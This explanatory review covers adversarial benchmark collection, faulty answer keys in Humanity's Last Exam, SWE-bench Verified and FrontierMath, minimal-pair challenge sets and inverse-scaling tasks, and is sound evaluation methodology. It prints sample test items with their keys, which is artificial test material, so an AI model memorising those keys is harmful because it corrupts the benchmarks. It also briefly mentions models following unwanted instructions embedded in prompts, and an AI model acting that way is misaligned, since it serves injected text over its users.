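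Neither method explains why a model fails. Lee and colleagues ran an experiment to test one possible cause, difficulty with the Korean language. They took 200 questions that depend on knowledge of Korea, such as its laws and official standards, and translated the question text and answer options into English while leaving the images unchanged. If the models mainly had trouble reading Korean, the translation should have helped, but GPT-5's accuracy fell from 42.5% to 29.0% and Gemini 3 Flash's from 58.0% to 40.0%. Lee and colleagues conclude that the models lack local knowledge. The translation also removed Korean official terms that may have served as clues, so the experiment is better evidence against a language problem than for a lack of local knowledge.

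### Whether training on collected failures helps elsewhere

Adversarial NLI collected model failures for use as training data as well as a test. If the failures came from a general weakness, a model trained on them should also improve on text that nobody wrote to trick it.

In Adversarial NLI, Nie and colleagues replaced part of RoBERTa's ordinary training data with an equal amount of the collected data. The model's accuracy on round 1 items rose from 45.1% to 72.6%, but its accuracy on the two ordinary data sets hardly changed, going from 92.5% to 92.3% on one and from 89.8% to 90.3% on the other.

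They also tried RoBERTa on the stress tests by Naik and colleagues, with and without the collected items in its training data. Adding the items raised its accuracy on numerical reasoning from 62.1% to 80.6%, but on negation only from 61.9% to 62.2%. A likely reason is that workers wrote far more about numbers than they wrote negations. In round 1, 30% of their statements contained a number and 6% a negation, compared with about 8% and 16% in one of the ordinary data sets. Workers were looking for whatever fooled the model and had no particular reason to cover negation.

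Two experiments from 2021 compared adversarial collection with ordinary collection more directly. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned workers to write questions either against a live model or without one. Random assignment matters because people who choose to attack a model may differ from those who choose ordinary writing work. The researchers then trained various models on each kind of question. Models trained on the adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial data sets, but they did worse on a varied collection of test sets from other domains.

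Mixing adversarial and ordinary data may avoid some of that loss in performance. Kiela and colleagues describe an earlier question-answering study in which training only on adversarial questions hurt performance on ordinary ones, while training on both kept it about the same or slightly improved it.

The second experiment tested whether the result would change if the loop ran longer. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) collected natural language inference data over 20 rounds from three groups of workers. One group wrote without a model, one wrote against a fixed model, and one wrote against a model that the researchers retrained after every round. To make 20 rounds affordable, they used only ten passages. Each group wrote 550 statements per round, and other workers labelled every statement without seeing the writer's label.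 The researchers kept a statement if the first three workers agreed on its label or, when they disagreed, if four out of five agreed.

For the final test, three of the researchers and five invited specialists wrote 1,000 new statements about the same passages without using a model. After checking the labels, they kept 979. Unlike a set of collected failures, a set written this way does not favour the adversarial groups.

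After the first four rounds, the model trained on ordinary data, written without a target model, was the most accurate. Its accuracy then levelled off, while the models trained on adversarial data kept improving. After 20 rounds, the model trained on data from the group with the changing target made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary data. The model trained on data from the group with the fixed target came in between, and the differences between all three were statistically significant. The changing-target group's model also learned from fewer statements than the ordinary-data model (6,911 compared with 7,684), because checkers had rejected more of that group's work.

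Wallace and colleagues found that the statements written against the changing target had more varied vocabulary and sentence structure than ordinary ones, and fewer accidental clues to the correct label. Workers facing a changing target have a reason to vary what they write, since a trick that earned a bonus in one round may stop working once the model has trained on it. Over the rounds, these workers fooled the model less and less often, while those with the fixed target succeeded about as often in late rounds as in early ones.

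The early rounds fit the finding by Kaushik and colleagues, who ran only one round of adversarial collection. The later gains do not contradict that finding, because the two studies tested different things. Kaushik and colleagues tested their models on data from other domains. The 20-round study trained its models on hundreds of statements about each of the ten passages, then tested them on new statements about those same passages. It therefore shows that many rounds of adversarial collection can cover a few passages better than ordinary writing does. Wallace and colleagues hoped that the same would hold with many more passages, but they did not test the models on new passages.

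## Telling a model's failure from a faulty question

A collection of failures contains a larger share of faulty questions than the pool it came from, and that share grows as the target model improves. A short formula shows how quickly it grows.

### The share of wrong keys among collected failures

Let e be the share of candidate items that have a wrong key, a the target model's accuracy on sound items, and f the chance that an item with a wrong key counts as a failure. Of all candidates, a share ef have a wrong key and get through. Another share, (1 − e)(1 − a), are sound items that the model really failed. The share of wrong keys among the kept items is therefore

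ef / (ef + (1 − e)(1 − a)).

The value of f is usually high, because a model that answers correctly cannot match a wrong answer key. It is below 1 because a model sometimes makes the same mistake as the contributor, picks the key's wrong option by chance, or has seen the key in training.

The table assumes e is 5% and f is 95%. Its last column also assumes a check that removes 80% of the wrong keys and no sound items.

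| Model's accuracy on sound items | Wrong keys among kept items | Wrong keys after the check |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9% | 2% |
| 80% | 20% | 5% |
| 95% | 50% | 17% |
| 99% | 83% | 50% |

The contributors are equally careful in all four rows. A check that leaves a fairly clean set when the model is 80% accurate leaves a set with one in six keys wrong when the model is 95% accurate. To bring that share back to 5%, the organisers would need a check that removes about 95% of the wrong keys.

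If an item is kept only when several target models are all marked wrong on it, 1 − a becomes the chance that all of them fail a sound item, and f becomes the chance that none of them matches a wrong key. Each extra model removes some sound items but very few faulty ones, so adding models usually raises the share of faulty items among those kept.

Even a low error rate among submissions can therefore become a high error rate among the questions that get past the models. In Humanity's Last Exam, about 19% of attempts got past the target models. If 4% of all attempts had a wrong key, and 95% of those got past the models (f = 95%), then about 20% of the attempts that got past had a wrong key. The true figure depends on how often contributors resubmitted the same question, and reviewers later removed some of the errors.

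When a model fails an item with a wrong answer key, it may also have failed with the right key. The formula therefore gives the share of failures that are useless as evidence, which is larger than the share in which the model was right.

The same arithmetic helps people who are looking for faulty items. With 1,000 candidates and a model that is 95% accurate, about 95 items count as failures, and these include 47 or 48 of the 50 wrong keys. An auditor can therefore find nearly all the wrong keys by reading only the failures, about a tenth of the items.

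### What five audits counted

In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported an audit of part of Humanity's Last Exam, which The Decoder covered in *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The exam's organisers, Phan and colleagues, later added their own estimates to their paper. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews the whole public set. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of a coding benchmark, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* gives the results of a review of advanced mathematics problems.

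The percentages are not directly comparable, because the auditors looked at different kinds of items and used different definitions of a fault.

| Items examined | What counted as a fault | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions | The answer conflicts with peer-reviewed literature | 29% ± 3.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam, public set | Experts disagree with the answer | 15.4% |
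| Humanity's Last Exam, biology, chemistry and health questions | Experts disagree with the answer | about 18% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, text-only questions | Auditors revised the question or the answer | about 26% (calculated below) |
| SWE-bench Verified, 138 of 500 problems, all of which a strong model often failed | A serious fault in the tests or the description | at least 59.4% |
| FrontierMath, all 350 original problems | Epoch AI corrected or removed the problem | 42% |

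### Three estimates for Humanity's Last Exam

FutureHouse checked 321 questions from Humanity's Last Exam using Crow, an AI agent that searches scientific papers, and independent subject experts. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research directly contradicted around 30% of the official answers and supported around 50%, while the remaining 20% or so depended on interpretation. The questions make up only 13% of the public set and cover two subjects, so the result does not carry over to other parts of the exam, such as mathematics.

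The organisers' figure of about 18% comes from a similar group of questions that also includes health. It rises to 25% if one expert's dissent is enough to flag a question. Most of the gap between 18% and 29% may therefore come from different rules for counting faults, rather than from disagreement about the questions' quality.

All of these faults survived an earlier clean-up. When Phan and colleagues finalised the set at 2,500 questions in April 2025, they removed every error correctly reported through their bounty. Model scores stayed about the same, but this is weak evidence about how many errors were left, because the scores were so low. Removing 10% of the questions, all of them faulty, would have raised a score of 8% to only about 9%.

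Zhai and colleagues at Alibaba did the most thorough review. Outside experts judged the question, the answer and the worked solution separately. Several models then attempted each question eight times, and in-house experts made the final decision, using the models' answers only as a sign of a possible fault. They found that 668 questions needed no change. For questions that looked repairable, two outside teams independently proposed corrections, and in-house experts chose between them or combined them. They approved 1,143 revised questions and classed the other 689 as uncertain.

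Fewer than 1,832 keys were wrong, because some revisions changed only the worked solution, which isn't scored, and an uncertain question may be sound. But many keys were wrong. One medical question described a complete palsy of the nerve that moves most of the eye muscles, and the key placed the damage in the wrong part of the brainstem. A computing question asked how often a large model should accept words proposed by a small one when both are the same model. In theory it should always accept them, but the key gave a lower rate because of tiny numerical differences between computer operations.

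Zhai and colleagues then tested models on the text-only questions before and after the repairs. Scores rose by an average of 7 to 10 percentage points overall, and by 30 to 40 points on questions where the team had changed the question or the answer. GPT-5.2, for instance, went from 33.4% to 43.3% overall and from 14.4% to 52.5% on the changed questions. Since the other questions stayed the same, dividing the overall gain by the gain on the changed questions shows that the changed ones made up about 26% of the text-only set. Results for most of the other models give the same share.

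These figures allow a rough test of the formula. GPT-5.2 failed 86% of the changed questions in their original form, so f was high, though below the 95% assumed above. About a third of its failures were on these questions. The share was about 30% for Grok 4.1, the weakest model tested, and about 35% for Gemini 3 Pro, the strongest. The share rises with accuracy, as the formula predicts, but only slightly, because even the strongest model got fewer than half of the original questions right.

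Faulty questions did not cause all of those failures. After the repairs, GPT-5.2 still got almost half of the changed questions wrong, and its total number of failures fell by only about 15%.

All seven models in the results scored higher on the repaired questions than on the rest of the set, though for Gemini 3 Pro the difference was tiny. Grok 4.1 scored 43% on the repaired questions and about 24% on the others. One explanation is that an easy question could get into the exam only if its answer key was wrong, so correcting the key makes it easy again. Another is that the rest of the set includes the uncertain questions, and wrong keys among those would lower the scores there. The repairs may also have moved some keys towards the answers that models tend to give, because models suggested some of the corrections. Experts made the final choice, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

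The repairs also changed how overconfident the models appeared. Zhai and colleagues measured calibration error, the mismatch between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy, and found that GPT-5.2's fell from 63 to 28 on the changed questions. When the answer key is wrong, a model that is right and confident appears to have made a confident error. A bounty that pays most for confident errors, as Beat the Machine did, would pay its top rate for many such cases unless the judges caught them.

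### When experts disagree with the key

An expert's disagreement with the answer key does not prove that the key is wrong. The expert may have made a mistake, the question may leave out an assumption so that both answers are right under different conventions, or the evidence in the field may be divided.

Experts' mistakes alone can produce a lot of disagreement with an answer key. Suppose every key in a set is correct, and three experts each solve every question, with an independent 10% chance of a mistake. At least one of them will disagree with the key on 27% of the questions, but two or more will do so on only about 3%. A rule that treats a question as faulty whenever one expert disagrees would therefore greatly overstate the number of faulty questions.

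The organisers' figures do not fit that pattern. On the biology, chemistry and health questions, disagreement fell only from 25% to 18% when a lone dissenter was no longer enough to count as disagreement. If independent slips had caused most of it, we would expect a much larger drop. On many of these questions, several experts probably disagreed with the key for a shared reason. The key may have been wrong, the question may have been unclear, or the experts may not have known a specialist convention.

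Counting experts' votes cannot settle whether the model failed or the question was faulty. Contributors wrote many of the questions to require rare knowledge, so a question's author may be right and three well-qualified outsiders wrong. Experts can also agree on a wrong answer key if they all learned the same mistake.

The problems with answers vary by subject. Among the questions that did not pass unchanged, Zhai and colleagues judged invalid about 37% of the answers in mathematics and 38% in biology and medicine. In engineering and the humanities, they classed roughly two thirds to three quarters of the answers as uncertain. Reviewers can often prove that a mathematics answer is wrong, but rejecting an answer in history may require showing that another interpretation is better.

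For scoring, though, a disputed reference answer causes much the same trouble as a wrong one. If half of the qualified experts would give the model's answer, we learn nothing useful about the model by marking it as a failure. Such a question could still test whether a model recognises that an issue is unsettled, but it would need a different answer key.

### Faulty tests in a coding benchmark

In SWE-bench Verified, a model receives a description of a problem in real software and has to change the code to fix it. Hidden tests serve as the answer key. OpenAI created this version in 2024 to remove bad problems. Three engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems, and 500 remained.

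For the later audit, OpenAI ran its o3 model on the benchmark 64 times and picked the 138 problems that it did not solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault they reported. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One set of tests required a function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests covered things that the description left out. One description covered a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests also checked fixes for two others. Another 5.1% had other faults.

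The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 often failed, and amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the full 500. The true share for the full set may be higher, because the audit did not cover the other 362 problems. However, o3 consistently solved those, which shows that their tests accept at least some solutions. Selecting the problems o3 failed concentrated the faulty items, just as building a benchmark from model failures would, although nobody had built this benchmark that way.

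In the same audit, GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not clearly specify, and the model's written reasoning shows that it had memorized the parameter from a later release of the software. A faulty item can therefore hide the effect of training on test material, since a model trained on the solution passes where an equally able model without that training fails.

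OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks are also broken.

### Errors in problems that experts had vetted

FrontierMath consists of original problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that staff believed most of the flags were valid. After a full human review, the version released on June 12 corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. This share may be higher than the first estimate because the human reviewers found errors that the first pass missed, or because it includes less serious ones.

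This figure covers the whole set, unlike OpenAI's 59.4%. Faulty problems would have made up an even larger share of a strong model's failures. If a model solved 90% of the sound problems but was marked as failing 95% of the faulty ones, about 87% of its apparent failures would have been on faulty problems. The share would be lower if many of the corrections were minor.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that the corrected version shows a significant increase in AI mathematical ability. Errors in the earlier version may have hidden at least part of that increase.

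### What each remedy catches and costs

The most direct way to validate a key is to have experts solve the question without seeing the key. They can find wrong keys and missing assumptions in any subject, and they are less likely to accept a plausible but wrong solution than reviewers who read the solution first. But this is slow. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher several hours, and the hardest take days. Reviewers for Humanity's Last Exam did not have to verify a solution if doing so would take more than five minutes. At that limit, one reviewer could look at 2,500 questions in about 210 hours. Having two experts each spend four hours solving every question would take 20,000 hours.

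Organisers can save money by having people solve only a sample of the questions. For Humanity's Last Exam, students solved some of the questions in full, and Phan and colleagues used the errors this revealed to improve the set. Checking a sample gives an estimate of how common errors are, but it corrects few of them directly. If the sample is small, the estimate is also imprecise. If people check 50 items, the minimum in the Inverse Scaling Prize, and agree with every answer, up to about 6% of the keys could still be wrong. The table above shows how much harm a 5% error rate can do. The Inverse Scaling Prize did not keep only the questions that models failed, so wrong keys were less of a problem for its sets.

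Checking answers against published research is much faster, especially when an AI agent does the searching. It works best for factual questions in well-studied fields, and helps little with a new mathematics problem or a calculation with invented numbers. The literature can also be wrong. In *sweenesm's Shortform*, sweenesm describes writing a question for Humanity's Last Exam about an area where researchers had published false ideas and later corrected them. sweenesm hoped that models would repeat the old mistake. The organisers rejected the question for unknown reasons, but a similar one could have a correct answer key that conflicts with many published papers. An expert would have to read the papers and decide which still hold.

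Paying for reports of errors brings in people whom the organisers would never have thought to hire, but the organisers have to investigate every false report. Coverage is uneven, because people report errors on questions they understand. Few people may be able to spot an error in a very specialised question, which is also the kind that the original reviewers were least able to check. FutureHouse's results came out four months after the bounty for Humanity's Last Exam closed, so the bounty had clearly missed many doubtful answers, at least in chemistry and biology.

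Auditors can repair or remove a faulty item. Removal takes little work and avoids introducing new mistakes, but it can change what a set measures. Zhai and colleagues repaired questions only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where experts could settle the answers reliably. If a tester dropped all the uncertain questions, the set would lose much of its coverage of engineering and the humanities. Repair preserves the range of subjects but needs more expert time and a second check of the new answer key. Epoch AI corrected most of the faulty FrontierMath problems, though it removed 7 of the 50 problems in the hardest tier and 5 of the 300 others.

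Auditing only a model's failures biases its score. Auditors fix the answer-key errors that lowered the score but never see the errors that the model's answers happened to match, so their corrections can only raise it. Checking a random sample of the model's successes as well would show how large this bias is.

The remaining remedy is to delay payment until someone has validated the key. This gives contributors a reason to check their work before submitting it, though the delay itself doesn't find errors. How much it helps depends on how reliably validators catch wrong keys. Suppose that a sound question that defeats the models takes ten hours to write, a careless one with a wrong key takes one hour, and each earns 500 dollars. Without validation, careless work pays 500 dollars an hour and sound work pays 50. If validators catch 80% of the wrong keys, careless work still pays 100 dollars an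 hour on average. They would have to catch more than 90% for sound work to pay better.

Validation also delays payment to honest contributors, who may lose the money altogether if a validator wrongly disagrees with them. This risk is greatest for contributors whose answers are correct but unusual. Organisers can reduce it by letting the contributor see the objection and respond before a second expert decides. This takes more time but gives the second expert the strongest case for the original answer key.

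## Building a challenge set around one stressor

After reviewers confirm that a failure is real, its cause may still be unclear. A challenge set can help find the cause if its makers rule out other explanations.

### From one question to a test

Suppose a museum's chatbot sometimes gives visitors the wrong ticket price, and testers suspect it overlooks exceptions. Their stressor is a phrase that states an exception. Their control item is a question without one: "Members enter free. Ana is a member, and today is Sunday. Does Ana enter free?" Adding "except on Sundays" to the first sentence changes the correct answer from yes to no. The task stays the same because both items require applying a rule to the same facts about Ana.

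A model could still get both items in this pair right by answering "no" whenever a rule contains "except", without working out whether the exception applies. Two more versions of the rule can expose this shortcut and show whether extra words alone cause errors.

| Rule | Correct answer | Likely reason for a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Members enter free. | Yes | The model cannot apply the rule |
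| Members enter free except on Sundays. | No | It overlooks the exception |
| Members enter free except on Mondays. | Yes | It reacts to the word "except" |
| Members enter free even on Sundays. | Yes | The extra words confuse it |

The last rule is as long as the second and also mentions Sundays. If the model fails on both rules equally often, it probably has no particular difficulty with exceptions.

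The testers then write several hundred groups like this one about other rules. In half of them the answer to the control question is no, so a model cannot score well by always giving the same answer. People who have not seen the answer key then answer the questions. If they agree on the controls but not on the stressed items, the edit has probably made the question unclear. For instance, "Members enter free and children pay half price except on Sundays" doesn't make clear whether members pay on Sundays.

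The term "minimal pair" comes from linguistics, where it means two words that differ in a single sound, such as "pat" and "bat". Between 2018 and 2020, researchers worked out much of how to use minimal pairs to test language models, in stress tests, contrast sets and CheckList templates.

### Stress tests: automatic edits

A program produced Naik and colleagues' stress tests by editing existing items according to fixed rules. Some edits, such as adding the clause "and false is not true", leave every answer unchanged, so the original answer key still applies. Others determine the answer, so the rule has to supply a new key, which can be wrong.

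For their antonym test, Naik and colleagues replaced one word of a sentence with its opposite and labelled the new sentence a contradiction of the original. The label is right for "I love the Cinderella story" and "I hate the Cinderella story", but it can be wrong for figures of speech or words with several meanings. Three people checked 100 random pairs, and at least two of them judged only 86 to be contradictions. A model that understood every sentence correctly might therefore score only about 86%.

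The models lost far more than that. Five of the six scored between 6% and 15%, and the best scored 36%, while guessing would score 33%. In most of their errors, they predicted that the second sentence followed from the first, probably because the two sentences shared nearly all their words. But the test contains only items whose correct answer is "contradiction". It has no control items in which a synonym replaces the word and the second sentence does follow, so the low scores could come from not knowing antonyms, relying on shared words, or both.

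The negation test has a better control, the version with the harmless clause "and true is true". Across the six models, accuracy averaged 23 points lower with the negated clause than on the original items, but only 6 points lower than on that control. The models more often answered that the second sentence neither followed from the first nor contradicted it, whereas false contradictions should have become more common if "not" had led them to predict contradictions. Naik and colleagues therefore attributed the drop more to the extra words than to the negation.

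A model may fail a stress test only because its training data had no similar examples. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020), a survey of such tests, describes checking this by training the model further on part of the stress test and then testing it on the rest. Naik and colleagues tried something similar by adding the negated clause to copies of their training items. One simple model's accuracy on the negation test rose from 51.4% to 68.9%, almost its score on ordinary items. When they changed the clause in the test to "green is not red", the same model scored 49.0%. It had learned to ignore one particular clause, so the final test in such a check needs new wording.

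### Contrast sets: edits by hand

Natural edits that change the answer are hard to make with automatic rules. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, had experts edit items from ten existing test sets by hand. A contrast set is a group of edited versions of one item, usually with a different correct answer. For example, replacing "once" with "before" in "Colonel Collins followed a normal progression once she was picked as a NASA astronaut" reverses the order of events.

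The experts did not check each edit against a model, because that would have steered them towards that model's weaknesses. For most of the data sets, an edit took one to three minutes, so 1,000 items took 17 to 50 hours.

On each of the ten data sets, a strong model scored between 5 and 26 points lower on the edited items than on the originals. To check whether the edits had simply made the items harder or less clear, the researchers themselves answered at least 100 original and edited items from four of the data sets, and none of them answered items they had written.

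| Data set | Drop for the model (points) | Drop for people (points) |
|---|---|---|
| IMDb (film reviews) | 9.6 | 0.4 |
| PERSPECTRUM (arguments for and against a claim) | 4.6 | 1.2 |
| Quoref (who or what a text refers to) | 15.1 | 6.8 |
| ROPES (applying a text to a new situation) | 15.2 | 3.0 |

The edits hardly affected people's scores on the film reviews, so the model's drop there points to a real weakness. On Quoref, people lost almost half as many points as the model, so part of the model's drop may come from items that are harder for everyone.

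Contrast sets usually mix several kinds of edit, so their makers have to label each edit by type before they can say what caused a drop in score. On DROP, a set of reading questions that require arithmetic or sorting, a model scored 67.5 on items that added reasoning steps but 47.3 on items that changed the order of events. Gardner and colleagues point out that contrast sets can reveal a weakness but cannot prove that a model has none, because nobody can write every possible edit.

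### CheckList: items from templates

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method and tool modelled on software testing. Users write a template such as "I {negation} {verb} the {thing}", and the program fills the slots with every combination of words from prepared lists, producing sentences such as "I didn't love the food".

CheckList has three types of test. The first uses short items with known answers. The second makes an edit that should not affect the output, such as changing the city in a tweet about an airline. The third makes an edit that should push the output in a known direction. For example, adding "You are lame" should not make a tweet's rating more positive. The second and third types need no known answer for the original text, because they compare two outputs of the same model.

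The simplest type of test has no built-in control, so its failure rates are easy to misread. Ribeiro and colleagues tested three commercial sentiment-analysis programs and two research models, BERT and RoBERTa. The table compares the five systems' failures on plain neutral sentences, such as "The company is Australian", and on negated ones, such as "This aircraft is not private".

| System | Failures on plain neutral sentences | Failures on negated neutral sentences |
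|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.0% | 40.4% |
| Google | 7.6% | 39.6% |
| Amazon | 4.8% | 74.2% |
| BERT | 94.6% | 98.4% |
| RoBERTa | 81.8% | 95.4% |

BERT has the highest failure rate in the last column, but it fails almost as often without negation because its training data had no neutral labels, only positive and negative ones. Negation has a much larger effect on the Amazon program. These differences are only rough estimates, because the sentences with and without negation come from different templates.

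The words that fill a template's slots can matter as much as the stressor. Ribeiro and colleagues gave a question-answering model texts such as "John is not a doctor, Mary is" and asked who was a doctor. The model wrongly chose the man 89.1% of the time when a man's name came first and a woman's second, but wrongly chose the woman only 3.2% of the time when the order was reversed. A tester who always put the man first would have blamed negation alone for a failure that also depended on gender.

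Filling a template with more words adds test items but doesn't necessarily reveal more bugs. In one experiment, 18 people with some experience in the field had two hours to test a model that recognises duplicate questions. The six who worked without help found an average of 2.2 significant bugs. Six who received a list of abilities to test found 5.5, and six who received both the list and templates found 6.2. Templates raised the number of items per test from 5 to 198, but most of the gain in bugs came with the list. With six people in each group, the difference between 5.5 and 6.2 could easily be chance.

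### The drop and the share of pairs right

Suppose testers give a model 500 minimal pairs and get these results:

| | Stressed item right | Stressed item wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Control right** | 340 | 90 |
| **Control wrong** | 20 | 50 |

The model gets 430 controls right (86%) and 360 stressed items right (72%), so the drop is 14 percentage points. The 340 pairs with two right answers and the 50 with none do not affect the drop. It depends only on the pairs in which the model got one item right:

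drop = (b − c) / n = (90 − 20) / 500 = 14%.

Here b is the number of pairs right only on the control, c the number right only on the stressed item, and n the number of pairs. The standard error of the drop is

√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n = √(110 − 9.8) / 500 = 2.0%.

Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of 14 points, plus or minus about 4. If the testers had used 500 controls and 500 unrelated stressed items, the same scores would have given plus or minus 5 points. They would have needed about 800 items of each kind to match the pairs' precision. Pairing helps because some questions are hard with or without the stressor, and comparing the two versions of each question removes that variation in difficulty.

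In 20 pairs, the model was right only on the harder item. Lucky guesses or answers that vary between runs could explain this. They probably also explain some of the 90 pairs where the model was right only on the easier item, which is why the formula subtracts one number from the other. If the stressor made no difference, the 110 pairs would split about evenly, and a split of 90 to 20 would almost never occur by chance.

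Testers can also measure how often the stressor makes a model fail a task it can otherwise do. The model failed 90 of the 430 stressed items whose controls it got right, or 21%. This figure is higher than the drop in accuracy because it excludes questions the model got wrong without the stressor, and it does not subtract the 20 pairs in which the model got the control wrong but the stressed item right.

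The model gets both members right in 340 of the 500 pairs, or 68%. Gardner and colleagues call the equivalent measure for larger groups contrast consistency. Counting whole pairs is especially useful when the edit reverses the answer. If yes is correct for half of the controls, a model that always answers yes scores 50% on both the controls and the stressed items, so the drop is zero, but it gets no pair completely right. Random guessing would get 25% of the pairs right.

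A program that analyses sentence structure gave similar results. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase "with local US commanders" belongs to "talks", but in "They demanded talks with great urgency", "with great urgency" belongs to "demanded". The program analysed 64.7% of the original sentences and 46.0% of the edited ones correctly, but got both sentences right in only 17.3% of pairs. If the 64.7% figure also holds for the original sentences in the pairs, the program got exactly one sentence right in about 76% of pairs. Gardner and colleagues concluded that it hardly ever changed its analysis in response to the words after "with".

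The larger the groups, the smaller the share in which a model gets every item right. A model that gets 90% of items right, with unrelated errors, gets every item right in 81% of pairs but only 59% of groups of five. These shares can be compared only between sets with groups of the same size.

The standard error formula assumes that the pairs are independent, but pairs from the same template rarely are. If 500 pairs come from five templates and the model fails every pair from one of them, the testers have found one problem, not 100. They can calculate the drop for each template separately to see how much it varies. With only a few templates, the uncertainty will be much larger than plus or minus 4 points.

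### Larger models that do worse

The Inverse Scaling Prize, a 2022 contest, sought data sets on which larger language models do worse. The organisers compared each data set's results across models, the largest trained with up to about 100,000 times as much computing power as the smallest. Larger models usually do better, so a steady fall in scores as models grow suggests that something in the task hurts their performance.

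McKenzie and colleagues set the contest's minimum at 300 items after estimating how many it would take to show a clear trend on a task where larger models were known to improve. On most of the 11 winning tasks, performance declined as models grew in most series of models, and human workers agreed with nearly all the answers they checked. The declines are therefore unlikely to be due to quirks of one company's models or faulty answer keys.

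McKenzie and colleagues proposed four causes and assigned each winning task to one of them.

| Proposed cause | Example | Correct answer | Wrong answer that larger models favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised text outweighs the instruction | Write a quote that ends in the word "heavy": Absence makes the heart grow | heavy | fonder |
| The model imitates mistakes in its training text | If John has a pet, he has a dog. He has no dog. Is it correct to conclude that he has no pet? | Yes | No |
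| The real task resembles an easier one | Round 93786.33378597 to 2 significant digits | 94000 | 93786.33 |
| Correct examples in the prompt suggest a wrong rule | A bet had a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5. David won $5. Was the bet a good decision? | No | Yes |

The bet comes from a task called Hindsight Neglect. The prompt starts with ten worked examples in which every good bet wins and every bad bet loses. A model could learn from them either to calculate the expected value or to look only at the outcome. The two rules give different answers to the final question, because David won a bad bet. The third cause also covers NeQA, a set of negated multiple-choice questions.

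The organisers inferred these causes mainly from the tasks and the trends, without testing each one in an experiment. This matters for the example about John, which comes from Modus Tollens, a set named after this form of argument. The answer to all 1,236 of its questions is yes. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that larger models had learned a common human error in logic, but acknowledge a serious limitation in the set. Most models scored close to either 100% or 0%, as they would if each leaned towards yes or no on prompts of this kind.

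Adding invalid arguments would help separate the two explanations. "If John has a pet, he has a dog. He has no pet. Is it correct to conclude that he has no dog?" uses almost the same words as the original, but the answer is no because the first sentence does not mean that all dogs are pets. A model that always answered no would get this item right and the original wrong.

### Failures that later models overcame

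Soon after the contest, *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested the 11 winning tasks on PaLM, a series of Google language models. The largest PaLM model was trained with about five times as much computing power as any model in the contest. As the models grew, accuracy still fell steadily on only four tasks. On six it fell and then rose, and on one it rose throughout.

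Wei and colleagues hypothesize that small models guess because they can do neither the real task nor the easier one it resembles. On this account, medium-sized models master the easier task and confidently give its answer, while the largest models can tell the two tasks apart. Wei and colleagues did not test this hypothesis.

PaLM's accuracy turned upward on six tasks, but according to McKenzie and colleagues, the largest PaLM model still did worse than small PaLM models on four of them. On the negation task, Wei and colleagues found that even the best model was close to guessing.

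GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, also had mixed results. On Hindsight Neglect, accuracy had fallen steadily over four earlier OpenAI models, but OpenAI reported that GPT-4 got every item right. McKenzie and colleagues received GPT-4's results on five other tasks, and it did well on three, including Modus Tollens. The Modus Tollens result is hard to interpret because a model that always answers yes also gets a perfect score. On Memo Trap, the task about misquoting famous phrases, GPT-4 did worse than guessing and worse than every GPT-3 model.

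These results only partly fit the proposed causes. McKenzie and colleagues expected that more capable models could overcome misleading examples and tempting easier tasks, but found it harder to predict what would happen with memorised text and imitated mistakes. Models can also improve with size at first and then get worse, as they did on a task where text in the prompt contains unwanted instructions.

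Some failures depended on the prompt as well as the model. When Wei and colleagues added one solved example to the prompt, none of the four remaining tasks still showed a steady decline. When the example also included step-by-step reasoning, PaLM models of every size got almost all the Modus Tollens items right. The models could give the right answers, but the original prompts had not elicited them. Such fixes matter less in ordinary use because people seldom supply a solved example.

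A failure on a challenge set is evidence about a particular model with a particular prompt. A downward trend isn't enough to show that the failure will last, because Hindsight Neglect had one too and that failure didn't last. The evidence would be stronger if the failure persisted in larger models, with clearer instructions and after a solved example. Old challenge sets are still useful for testing new models, but their old results may no longer hold.

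### Tasks that get worse with longer reasoning

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and letting them reason for longer often improves results. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which longer reasoning worsens performance. They found very little decline on the Inverse Scaling Prize tasks, so they built new tasks.

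In the simplest task, a prompt might say "You have an apple and an orange" and then ask how many fruits you have. The researchers put one to five irrelevant statements about probabilities, or irrelevant pieces of code, between the statement and the question. They wrote 2,500 questions of each kind. They measured the effect of reasoning length by giving the model different reasoning budgets, and separately by letting it answer each question five times and ranking the answers by length.

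Claude Opus 4 correctly answered nearly all the questions with probability statements when it used little or no reasoning. With long reasoning, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% on those questions and to about 80% on the questions with computer code. OpenAI's o3 stayed fairly stable on the probability questions when the researchers set its reasoning budget, and improved on the code questions. The set has the same flaw as Modus Tollens because the correct answer was always 2, so a model could get a perfect score without counting anything.

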